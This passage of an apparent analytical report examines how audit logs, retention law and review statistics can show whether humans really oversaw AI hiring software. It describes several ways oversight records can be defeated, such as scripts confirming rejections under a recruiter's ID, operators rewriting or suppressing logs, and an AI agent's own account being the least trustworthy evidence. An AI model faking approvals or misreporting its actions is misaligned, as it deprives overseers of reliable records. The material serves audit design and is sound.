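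At one event per second, publishing a root for every 100 events gives the operator 100 seconds to rewrite events before publication. Recruiters work more slowly, and 100 entries might take hours on a quiet day, so hiring software should publish at fixed times instead. The operator can also delay publication, so someone has to watch for late roots.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only where the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust. Employers, vendors and regulators can usually agree on a timestamping authority, so a blockchain seems unnecessary for most oversight records. In either case, the employer still has to keep the log entries, because a published root can't be used to verify a log that no longer exists.

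### What cryptography leaves undetected

| Problem | With a hash chain that only the employer holds | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits an entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Detectable | The chain itself |
| Someone cuts off the last entries | Not detectable | A root or a count of entries that an outsider received after those entries |
| The key holder rebuilds and re-signs the chain | Not detectable | An earlier root in an outsider's hands |
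| The employer shows different versions to different readers | Not detectable | Readers who compare roots, or a single public root |
| Someone records a false entry at the time | Not detectable | Independent evidence of the event |
| The software never records an event | Not detectable | A count from another source, such as the mail server |

The first four problems have a technical solution, provided an outsider received a root at the right time, but the last two don't. If a script confirms a rejection under the recruiter's number, the software will hash, chain and timestamp the false entry just as it would the record of a real review. The investigator can then prove that nobody has changed the entry since, which may make it look more reliable than it is.

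The vendor can make approvals harder to fake. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attaching a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action. If the recruiter's private key is on a card she carries, neither an agent nor an administrator can sign for her without the card, though she can still sign without reading anything.

Missing events are harder to detect. If entries are numbered, removing number 212 and leaving its neighbours creates a visible gap, but there is no gap if a review or letter never received a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. Racioppi claims completeness for Mandato because every request has to go through the proxy, but that covers only the tools behind the proxy and depends on the employer not opening another route to them.

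### Whether an action may go ahead before its record exists

Suppose the mail server sends the letter at 14:30:00 and the software is set to save the log entry two seconds later. If the computer crashes in between, the letter has been sent but the entry is lost. A hash chain would not reveal this, because the entry was never added to it.

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the performance lost by avoiding this. The paper presents the second version of RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that checks AI requests against a policy and issues a signed receipt for each decision. Beshane rebuilt it because the first version's released prototype hadn't reproduced its reported performance. In the new version, the operator can choose how long the software waits before it releases a decision. The measurements are from an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel workers.

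| Setting | What the software waits for | Median delay | Requests per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence | Nothing | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Buffered | A signed record that a crash could still erase | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Synchronised | Confirmation that the record is in permanent storage | 16 ms | About 242 |

In the buffered setting, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable, so an investigator can see which guarantee applied. In the synchronised setting, most of the 16-millisecond delay is queueing, because the software saves records one at a time to preserve their order. With a single worker, the delay was about 4 milliseconds. If storage fails, the software stops accepting new requests instead of continuing with a gap in the log.

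The slow setting is easily fast enough for hiring software. At 242 requests per second, it could save a durable record for each of the 350 rejection letters before that letter is sent, adding about a second and a half in total. A service that handles thousands of requests per second would have to save records in groups, divide the work, or accept some risk of losing records.

The reverse order is better for a halt. If someone presses "stop" because the software is sending wrong letters, the system should stop first and save the record afterwards, even if that risks losing the entry. Saving the record first would be dangerous because a full disk could then prevent the system from stopping.

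The receipts could also be useful outside the company, because a client who keeps one can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record and its inclusion proof. If employers attached a receipt to each rejection letter, the woman would have a small piece of evidence that the employer couldn't change.

Beshane acknowledges several limits. The prototype doesn't verify the user identities or times that other software passes to it, so a script that claimed to be employee 4471 would get a valid receipt. Someone with root access could replace the code, keys and logs together. An operator could restore an older copy of the whole log or suppress records not yet covered by a signed root. An operator could also keep two versions of the log without being detected, unless outsiders compared them. The tests ran on one computer with one simple policy.

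### Write-once storage and SEC Rule 17a-4

Some organisations avoid much of this cryptography by using write-once storage, which lets them add records but not change or erase them. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require securities brokers and dealers to keep their electronic records in write-once storage. An amendment adopted in 2022 lets them use an audit trail instead.

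The audit-trail option allows a firm to modify or delete a record, as long as the system keeps a complete history of every modification and deletion, including the date and time and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original record. Under such a rule, the employer could change "CV not opened" to "CV opened", but the investigator would see both versions, the time of the change and the administrator's name.

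Write-once storage offers stronger protection against an administrator who wants to change old entries, but Crosby and Wallach point out that its security depends on the equipment working as promised. An employer with physical control of the device could still replace it with a new one that contains a cleaner log, and without an outside root, the investigator might not notice. Write-once storage also makes it harder to erase personal data when the law requires it.

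The audit-trail option handles corrections better, and mistakes in hiring records are common enough for that to matter. But the rule doesn't require hash chains or outside roots to protect the history, so an administrator who can edit both a record and its history can change both without detection. The employer can make such changes detectable by hash-chaining the history and sending the chain's root to an outsider. For purely internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

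### Grades of evidence

Records differ widely in how well they are protected against alteration, so investigators need a way to compare them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale based on who could have altered a record without detection.

| Grade | Record | What could still go undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The AI agent's own account | Changes by the agent or anyone else |
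| 1 | Logs that the provider or operator controls | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree, with the root in the hands of an outside witness | Records that the provider fabricated before committing them |
| 3 | Records from software running in a protected, attested environment | Compromise of that environment |

In grade 3, the software runs in a part of the processor that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to tamper with. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code. This makes it much harder for the vendor to generate a fake ranking or click.

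The scale is for audits of AI agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional audit enough for a classifier that scores applications for a human decision-maker, but their question about who could have altered a record also applies to the hiring log. An employer that keeps its own chain and signs it with its own key gets only grade 1. It reaches grade 2 when an outsider witnesses the roots. They suggest grade 2 as the minimum for high-risk uses but call this provisional. Their numerical study uses assumed probabilities, so nobody has yet shown that investigators make fewer mistakes with grade 2 evidence.

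An audit gets the grade of the weakest record on which its conclusion depends. This prevents an employer from hiding one editable spreadsheet among a thousand well-protected entries. But the rule seems too strict where records confirm each other. If the employer's log and the mail company's log both show that the letter left at 14:30:00, an investigator has good reason to believe it, even though each record alone would be grade 1, because faking the time would require changes in both organisations.

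The grades don't measure how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that checked 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, reading stopped exactly at the tool's size limit. A hash of such a reading is correct, and an outsider can witness it, but it is evidence only about the part the tool read.

They therefore want each important record to include a declaration of whether the observation was complete, which cases it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. The employer might declare that the hiring log covers all 400 applications submitted through the website but leaves out those that arrived by email. If the woman had applied by email, the investigator would then know that the lack of an entry for her doesn't show whether anyone read her CV.

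## Who keeps the records, and for how long

Hash chains and outside witnesses don't help an investigator if the log entries are gone, and the law eventually allows the employer to delete them. The AI Act sets very different retention periods for the vendor's file and for the logs.

### Ten years for the file, six months for the logs

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same period applies to the documents on its quality management system and to its formal declaration that the system conforms to the Act. If the provider is outside the EU, Article 22 requires its authorised representative in the EU to also keep the technical documentation for ten years, and Article 23 requires an importer to keep the instructions for use. An investigator may therefore find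 a second copy that the provider can't quietly replace.

The ten years run from when the system is placed on the market, not from the decision in dispute. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first time someone makes a system available on the EU market. If the period starts with the first sale, a vendor that began selling a version in January 2028 could discard the file in January 2038, even if an employer had used that version to reject someone a month earlier.

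The minimum for logs is much shorter. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article specifies when the six months start, but the natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, from when the system makes it. The Digital Omnibus appears to have left both rules unchanged, since the amended text from Osborne Clarke matches an older copy of Article 19 from Holistic AI, an AI governance company, and the text of Article 26 on the European Commission's website.

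Article 26 requires an employer to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, mentions only the six months, so an employer could easily miss the other requirement. A rejected applicant may need months to find out about the software and get advice, and a claim for a defective product can arrive years later. An employer that deletes all its logs after exactly six months should be able to explain why that period suits recruitment.

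Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the technical file and the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law. The AI Act sets no separate period for that documentation, so an investigator has to look up the sector's rule for the type of record. For example, the EDPB (2026), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, cites anti-money-laundering rules that require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. A credit-scoring log isn't obviously either kind of data, so a bank can't assume that this period applies to it. The special rule for financial institutions applies regardless of what the software does, so it seems to cover a bank's recruitment logs as well.

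| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | 10 years | Placing on the market or putting into service |
| Instructions for use (Article 23) | Importer | 10 years | Placing on the market or putting into service |
| Logs (Article 19) | Provider, if it controls them | 6 months | Not stated, presumably each entry |
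| Logs (Article 26(6)) | Deployer, if it controls them | 6 months | Not stated, presumably each entry |
| Logs of financial institutions | The institution | Depends on financial services law | Depends on financial services law |

The technical documentation must be kept for twenty times the minimum period for the logs. Three years after the rejection, an investigator could read how the override button was supposed to work but have no log entry showing whether anyone pressed it.

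### Logs "under their control"

The Act doesn't define control, and with cloud software it is often unclear who has it. Suppose the vendor runs the ranking model on its own servers. The employer's recruiters see the rankings in a separate applicant-tracking system, which stores the applications and records the recruiters' clicks. The evidence about the woman's application is then in at least four places.

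| Event | Who holds the record | Duty in the AI Act to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 3.2 ranks her application at place 380 | Vendor | Article 19 |
| The recruiter opens the summary and agrees | Employer, in the tracking system | Article 26(6), if the tracking system counts as part of the AI system |
| The recruiter has permission to remove her from the rejection list | Employer, in account and staff records | None with a fixed period |
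| The rejection letter goes out | Mail company | None |

The second row is the most troublesome, because Article 26(6) covers only logs that the high-risk AI system itself generates. If the tracking system is a separate product, the employer can argue that the recruiter's clicks aren't AI logs and that the AI Act lets it delete them after a week. An investigator could reply that the vendor's instructions make the recruiter's confirmation a condition of using the software, so the confirmation screen is part of the system. That argument is reasonable, but an employer that wants to prove human oversight should keep the click records either way.

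The first row is also open to dispute, because "control" could mean storage or the power to decide what happens to the logs. If it means storage, the employer has no duty to keep logs held on the vendor's servers. If it means the power to decide, an employer that can export the logs may have to do so before the vendor's copy expires. Data protection law makes a similar distinction. As the EDPB explains, the controller determines why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. An employer remains responsible for its applicants' data when a cloud company stores them. The AI Act doesn't adopt these definitions, but the broader reading of control seems better, since otherwise a deployer could escape most of Article 26(6) by choosing cloud software. The vendor and the employer can also both have control, which is why the German data protection blog datenschutz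 notizen describes keeping the logs as a shared obligation.

An investigator may be unable to match the vendor's records to the employer's, even if both companies keep them. The vendor may identify the woman only as candidate 8f31, while the employer identifies her as application 217. If the employer deletes the list that matches the two IDs, nobody can tell which of the vendor's 400 rankings is hers.

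A third company may hold another part of the records. The ranking software might send each CV to a language model on an AI company's servers, and that company may have the only record of exactly what the model received and returned. Article 19 does not oblige it to keep such a record unless it is itself the provider of a high-risk system. But Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the AI company to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt from this requirement.

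### Contract terms and the authority's right of access

Article 25(4) covers the vendor's suppliers but not its customers, so the employer has to negotiate its own terms. These would repair most of the problems:

- Both sides keep their logs for the same period, which the employer sets to suit recruitment.
- Both logs contain the same identifier for each application, and both systems take the time from the same source.
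- The employer can export the entries at any time, together with an explanation of the status codes.
- The vendor gives notice before it deletes anything, and suspends deletion when the employer asks.
- The vendor hands over the logs when the contract ends.

Article 18(2) requires each member state to set conditions for keeping the technical documentation available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes, but Article 19 contains no such rule for logs. If the vendor becomes insolvent, an employer that has regularly exported the log entries is safer than one that has only the vendor's promise.

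Retention terms are of little use if nobody can carry them out. Sharma writes in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. An employer can check this in an afternoon by picking an application from five months ago and asking a member of staff to produce the ranking, the recruiter's decision and the letter. If retrieving them would take weeks or require a former employee's help, the policy needs work.

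A competent authority doesn't rely on the contract for access to logs. Under Article 21(2), it can make a reasoned request for access to the logs under the provider's control, and a foreign vendor's authorised representative must also give access to them. Article 26(12) requires the employer, as deployer, to cooperate with authorities, although it doesn't mention logs. The authority can therefore collect logs from both companies and compare them, which neither company may be able to do alone.

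However, neither the employer nor the rejected applicant can use Article 21(2). The authority must keep what it obtains confidential, so the applicant might learn its conclusion without seeing the log entries behind it. Article 21(2) also covers only logs that still exist.

### Eight months after the rejection

Suppose the AI Act's duties apply, and both companies delete their logs after exactly six months.

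| Date | What happens | What an investigator could obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September 2028 | The software ranks the woman's application, the recruiter agrees, and the letter goes out | The whole sequence, if the systems recorded it |
| 11 March 2029 | The vendor and the employer delete that day's entries | The technical documentation, staff records and the letter |
| 11 May 2029 | The woman learns from a former employee that the company used ranking software | The same |
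| 14 May 2029 | She complains, and the authority asks the vendor for its logs | The same, and no log entries |

Neither company has necessarily broken the rules on logs. If six months was an appropriate period for recruitment, they could delete the entries in March.

The employer may also have broken Article 26(11), which requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. If the employer had told the woman in September 2028, she would have had six months to act. But the paragraph sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't require the employer to mention when the logs expire. An employer could benefit from failing to give notice, because people who don't know about the software won't complain while the logs still exist.

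The investigator can still use staff records, which may show who was on duty and how much training they had, and old backups, which may contain a copy of the log. Without such a copy, she probably can't establish whether the recruiter looked at the application.

An investigator can be misled if the two companies keep their logs for different periods. If the vendor had kept its logs for a year and the employer for six months, the investigator might have the ranking and its main factor, "gap in employment", but nothing about the recruiter. The case would then look like an automated rejection even if the recruiter had studied the application for ten minutes. With the periods reversed, the investigator would know that the recruiter agreed with a ranking but not what the ranking was. The employer claims that a person made the decision, so it has its own reason to keep both sets of logs for longer.

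A retention period of a year would have been enough here. In general, a retention period should cover the time people need to find out about a decision, the time they have to complain, and the few days or weeks it takes to stop deletion at every company involved.

### Four years in California

In California, an employer would have had to keep its records of the woman's rejection until at least 11 September 2032. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced rules, effective 1 October 2025, that require employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. The four years run from when the record is made or the personnel action occurs, whichever is later, according to the California Employers Association's *AI and Employee Data* (2026).

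The previous retention period was two years. According to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025), the new rules apply even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the software facilitated it. Automated-decision data include whatever the system used or produced, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. Employers must also keep selection criteria and other records that concern an employment practice and affect an applicant.

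This is broader than Article 26(6) in a way that helps to prove oversight. The recruiter's clicks in the tracking system and her notebook would almost certainly count as records affecting an applicant, whether or not the AI system generated them. The employer couldn't delete the clicks early by arguing that the tracking system was a separate product.

But the rule applies to records that the employer or another covered organisation created or received, so it may not cover a vendor's log that the employer never received. Data Protection Report advises employers to put retention terms in vendor contracts, or to require vendors to provide or return the data. It also warns that screening tens of thousands of applicants produces a large volume of data, and that sensitive information may need extra security.

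The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, because its six-month minimum covers every high-risk system, from exam software to lifts, while California's rule is part of its employment discrimination law. National employment law in the EU can require longer retention. Where it doesn't, a European applicant may have one eighth as long as a Californian before the record is deleted.

### What data protection law permits

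An employer can't keep everything forever. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, organisations must erase personal data once they have achieved the purpose of processing and any statutory retention period has expired. As datenschutz notizen points out, the AI Act's minimum gives an organisation a clear justification for keeping logs for six months. After that, the organisation has to justify keeping them by the system's purpose, another law or a need of its own. An employer has good reason, for example, to keep a hiring record until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, but not to keep logs just because they might be useful one day.

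The GDPR doesn't require a single retention period for all data. The EDPB advises considering each piece of data according to its purpose. The employer could delete the stored copy of the CV after six months but keep a short oversight record for three years, showing the ranking, the recruiter's decision, and what she opened and when. An investigator could then still establish that a person decided before the letter went out, but could no longer judge whether the decision was sensible without the CV.

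Applicants also have rights over these entries. *EU Digital Laws*, a comparison of EU digital legislation published by the IAPP, warns that personal data in AI Act logs can complicate the rights to access, rectification, erasure and objection. Erasure causes the most difficulty for evidence. If the woman asks the employer the day after her rejection to delete everything about her, and it does, it destroys the records she will want in May. Article 17(3) of the GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure where it has a legal obligation to keep the data or needs them for legal claims, so the employer should keep the logs and explain why. If she knows about the software, she can also ask the employer under Article 18(1)(c) to preserve data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a claim.

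The log also shows when the recruiter started, how long she spent on each application and how often a colleague reversed her decisions. Her employer could use this to rank its recruiters by speed, which would give them a reason to review less carefully. The GDPR limits such reuse by barring an organisation from processing data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The employer should therefore decide in advance who may read the review times and for what purpose, and tell the recruiters.

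The AI Act gives the recruiter little protection. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers who "will be subject to the use" of a high-risk system, but it isn't clear that this includes the people who oversee it. Article 2(11) lets member states adopt rules that protect workers better, so how much detail a review log may include could differ between countries. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

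### Pseudonyms, separate content and deleted keys

Some technical measures reduce the conflict between privacy and evidence, but each makes the evidence weaker or easier to lose.

The simplest protection is a pseudonym. The log identifies the recruiter as "reviewer R-17", and someone outside her department keeps the list of names. Her manager can't casually look up how fast she works, but an investigator can ask for her name. The evidence depends on the list, so the employer has to keep it for as long as the log and protect it just as well against changes. If someone swaps two names on the list, an intact log will identify the wrong person. Some organisations might assign new pseudonyms every month. That protects staff better, but it hides patterns such as one reviewer confirming 4,000 rankings in a row.

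The employer can also store the content and the hashes separately. The EDPB recommends this for blockchains, where data is very hard to delete, and the same method works for an ordinary hash-chained log. The employer keeps the entry in a normal database and puts only a hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the entry and leaves the hash, so the rest of the chain remains verifiable.

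An ordinary hash isn't enough here, because short entries are easy to guess. If an entry contains only an application number from 1 to 400 and either "confirmed" or "changed", there are 800 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. The employer should therefore calculate the hash with a secret key or a long random value, and delete that secret along with the entry when the retention period ends. Until then, the investigator needs both the entry and the secret to check the hash, and an employer that loses the secret can no longer prove that the entry is genuine. After the deletion, the hash still shows that there was an entry at that place in the log, and the investigator can verify the entries around it, but she can't tell whether the missing one recorded a careful review or an automatic confirmation.

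The employer can also encrypt the entries and delete the key instead of the data. This is useful for backups and write-once storage, where single entries are hard to erase. If each applicant's entries have a separate key, the employer can make one person's entries unreadable without affecting the others. The EDPB cautions that encrypted personal data remain personal data, and that deleting the key doesn't help if someone has already copied it or later breaks the encryption.

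This makes it easy to destroy evidence. An administrator who deletes a 32-byte key destroys every entry that depends on it and leaves the hash chain intact. The system should log each key deletion, with the time, the person or program responsible and the retention rule that applied, so that an investigator can distinguish a key that expired on schedule from one that someone deleted on the day a complaint arrived.

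### Stopping deletion after a complaint or incident

An employer should stop routine deletion of the relevant records as soon as it learns of a complaint, an incident or an inquiry, a step lawyers call a legal hold. Articles 19 and 26(6) don't expressly require one, but an employer that keeps deleting the records in dispute is probably not cooperating with an authority under Article 26(12). In California, the duty to keep records extends to proceedings and investigations, according to *California's New Rules For Automated Employment Decision Systems*, a newsletter from the payroll company ADP.

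A hold has to reach every company that stores part of the sequence before that company deletes its logs. Suppose the woman had complained on 9 March 2029, two days before the deletion date, and the personnel department had forwarded her email on 13 March. The logs would already have been gone. A system that hides expired entries for 30 days before erasing them would prevent this, but those 30 days count as storage under the GDPR, so the employer must include them in the retention period it has to justify.

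The employer also has to decide what the hold covers. The entries on application 217 are enough to show whether a recruiter reviewed it, but a discrimination complaint requires comparison with other applicants. The hold should therefore cover all 400 applications, as well as the list of pseudonyms, the encryption keys, the permission history and the software's settings on that day. This means keeping data about 399 people who have no dispute with the employer, some of whom may have asked it to delete their data. Replacing their names with pseudonyms would limit the intrusion without losing the rankings.

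An employer that chooses the scope of a hold itself could preserve the week in which recruiters overrode twenty rankings and let a week with no overrides expire. The employer should record when it placed the hold, who decided on its scope and what it left out, and send a copy of that record to the vendor or the authority. It should also save the affected entries with their hashes and check them against any root hash that an outsider already has. Otherwise, an investigator would have to trust that nobody edited the entries while copying them.

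## What logs reveal about the quality of a review

Suppose the legal hold worked, and the investigator has the recruiter's unaltered entry from 14:29:05, linked to the right application. The entry records that she agreed with the rejection, but a reviewer can log an approval without thinking about the decision.

An approval in a log may reflect little or no review. A reviewer may confirm fifty cases with one click, the form may have "approve" ticked in advance, or a timer may fill in the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which law students checked court files on a website. After ten minutes, the website closed the case and marked every unanswered question "satisfied". The rule was harmless in an experiment that disclosed it, but in an employer's log it would create approvals under a recruiter's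 name for things she never looked at.

Even a deliberate click to confirm a ranking is weak evidence that the recruiter reviewed it carefully. If the ranking software is right 95% of the time, a recruiter who catches every error confirms 95% of the rankings, and one who never looks confirms all of them, so a single confirmation hardly helps to tell them apart. A hundred in a row would help more, because the careful recruiter would produce such a run only about 0.6% of the time. The investigator therefore needs to know how the recruiter worked across many cases, and the available signs are all indirect.

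### Review time

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors for denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that the doctors signed off on denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

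Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. Cigna responded in more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action by patients in California. There it says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' claims anyway. It says the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could do so efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

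No court has yet decided whether the figure is right. In spring 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits but allowed some of them to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the decision to let them continue to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The two sides expect to exchange briefs on the request until March 2027, and the trial is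 set for 30 November 2027.

The 1.2-second figure, if accurate, is an average over batches. A doctor who studied one claim for a minute and approved the other 49 without looking at them would average 1.2 seconds, and so would a doctor who glanced at all 50. Neither could have read 50 patient files in that minute, so the figure would rule out a review of every file. It might not rule out the much smaller check that Cigna describes, comparing a code with a policy. But if that is all the doctor does, she mostly repeats a comparison the software has already made, and her signature is poor evidence of medical judgement.

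Reviewers can also be fast for good reasons. The experiment by Worledge and colleagues concerned default judgments, which a creditor can obtain when the person it sues doesn't respond. Court staff in Los Angeles have to check these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built software that recommends an answer for each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file, and a person then decides. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it on 12 real cases each. The students who had the software took 25.9% less time per requirement and were 6.0% more accurate. When they checked the amount of the debt, they made 62% fewer errors in 30% less time. The case files averaged about 55 pages, so the students probably saved most of that time by searching less.

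Still, the students with the software accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, though they caught most of its mistakes. For human oversight, the share of defective cases caught matters more than accuracy, and it didn't always rise with accuracy. On the debtor's address, accuracy rose from 85% to 92% because the students with the software rejected fewer sound requests, but the share of defective cases caught fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case.

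A very short review time can therefore show that a recruiter didn't do a particular kind of review, if the investigator knows what the screen showed and what the check involved. A long time proves little, since she may have been on the phone. The investigator can learn more by comparing her times with those of colleagues who used the same screen and whose accuracy has been measured. If she spends 25 seconds on every application, whether the CV has one page or six, she probably isn't reading the CVs.

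### Workload

An investigator can often show that a thorough review was impossible without having any review times. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on limits to human review, gives the condition. If V outputs need review, each takes L minutes to review properly, and the reviewers have C minutes between them, they can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

If not, the share that can get a proper review is at most

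C / (V × L)

Suppose 600 applications arrive in a day, each needs three minutes of review, and one recruiter has seven hours. She has 420 minutes for 1,800 minutes of work. She can review at most 140 applications (23%) properly and ignore the other 460, or she can spend 42 seconds on each of the 600. Even if the log records a review of every application, she cannot have spent three minutes on each.

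According to the spreadsheet ProPublica saw, one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. This estimate depends on the number of claims, which Cigna did not discuss with the reporters, but not on the disputed 1.2-second figure.

The value of L is usually the weak point. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has a standard figure for how long a review should take. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on a default judgment request. Research assistants working for Worledge and colleagues audited 188 granted requests using detailed guidelines and took 14.1 minutes per request. Coverage is 28% if 14.1 minutes is the right value, but 67% if experienced attorneys need only six. The audit found that 4% of the requests had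 defects that should have prevented judgment, which suggests that the attorneys need more time but doesn't establish how much. In a dispute, the employer will argue for a low L and the applicant for a high one. The best way to settle the value would be a trial that times reviewers and checks their accuracy.

The formula also works only if all cases take about equally long or the reviewer doesn't choose among them by length. Suppose half of the 600 applications need one minute and half need five. The average is still three minutes, but a recruiter who does the short ones first can properly review 324 of them, or 54%. She would skip nearly all the difficult cases, where a person could probably have added most.

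Reviewers under time pressure may also become more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions came with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A recruiter in the same position might agree with the software more often, although hiring could differ from patent examination.

The investigator should use the workload from the week of the decision. An employer may have had enough recruiters planned when it bought the software but received far more applications since, partly because applicants now use AI to write them. Naito calculates that if the total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

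Low coverage is strong evidence that reviewers did not examine everything thoroughly. High coverage shows only that they could have done so.

### Override rate

A record without any overrides becomes much more informative if the investigator knows the software's error rate, e, from a source other than the recruiter's own decisions. If nobody overrode anything in n reviews, the share of errors that the reviewers catch is at most about

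3 / (n × e)

at 95% confidence. For 1,000 reviews and an error rate of 5%, this gives 3/50, or 6%. The software made about 50 errors, and reviewers who normally caught more than 6% of them would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no override at all.

If the error rate is e and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, each review leads to a justified override with probability e × c. The probability of no such override in n reviews is (1 − e × c)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once e × c exceeds about 3/n. Dividing by e gives a limit on c of about 3/(n × e).

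This relies on several assumptions:

- The error rate applies to the cases in question, so someone measured it on the same version of the software and on similar applications.
- Reviewers record every error they catch as an override. If the recruiter phones her manager instead, the log will make her look worse than she is.
- The errors are independent, and each has the same chance of being caught. If one bug misread every CV from the same university, the recruiter may have had one real chance to notice, and not 50.
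- The error rate is known exactly. If an auditor found ten errors in 200 rankings, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2.4%, and the limit would rise from 6% to about 12%.

The formula is useless when the software has made few errors. With 40 reviews and an error rate of 5%, it gives a limit of 150%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI and human roles in software security, proposes the rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This rule is too strict when there are few errors to catch. A recruiter who catches half of all errors would still have no overrides in 40 such reviews about 36% of the time.

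The Los Angeles court is a real example, although AI played no part in its decisions. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements that Worledge and colleagues audited, yet six had major defects that should have led to rejection. Six cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the court misses such defects. A court that usually caught 39% of them would still miss six in a row about one time in twenty.

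Appeals are usually a bad source for the error rate. UnitedHealth, another American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of care a patient should need. The software's claimed 90% error rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among the rest could be much lower. An investigator who put 90% into the formula would get a far too damning result. The error rate should come from a random sample that independent reviewers assess.

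An auditor also needs such a sample to check an employer's claim that its software hardly ever errs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the same statistics to calculate how many outputs someone has to check. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, an auditor needs about 3/q outputs in a row without an error. For an error rate below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 rankings without an error.

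An override rate above zero can also mislead. If the software makes errors in 5% of 1,000 cases and the recruiter overrides 5%, the rates match, but she may have changed 50 correct rankings and left all 50 errors uncorrected. The investigator has to check whether the recruiter overrode the rankings that were wrong.

### Material opened

A recruiter can't notice an error in material she never opened, so a record of what she opened is good evidence of which errors she could have caught.

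An experiment in Lijo's paper, published in October 2026, measures how much this matters. The reviewers were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5, not people. Each checked a short brief with nine financial figures from three companies. A brief contained either no error or one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could use a tool to look up lines of the companies' published accounts, one at a time, and the tool's server counted the lookups. Nine lookups were enough to check every figure. The instructions set the time lost at three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error.

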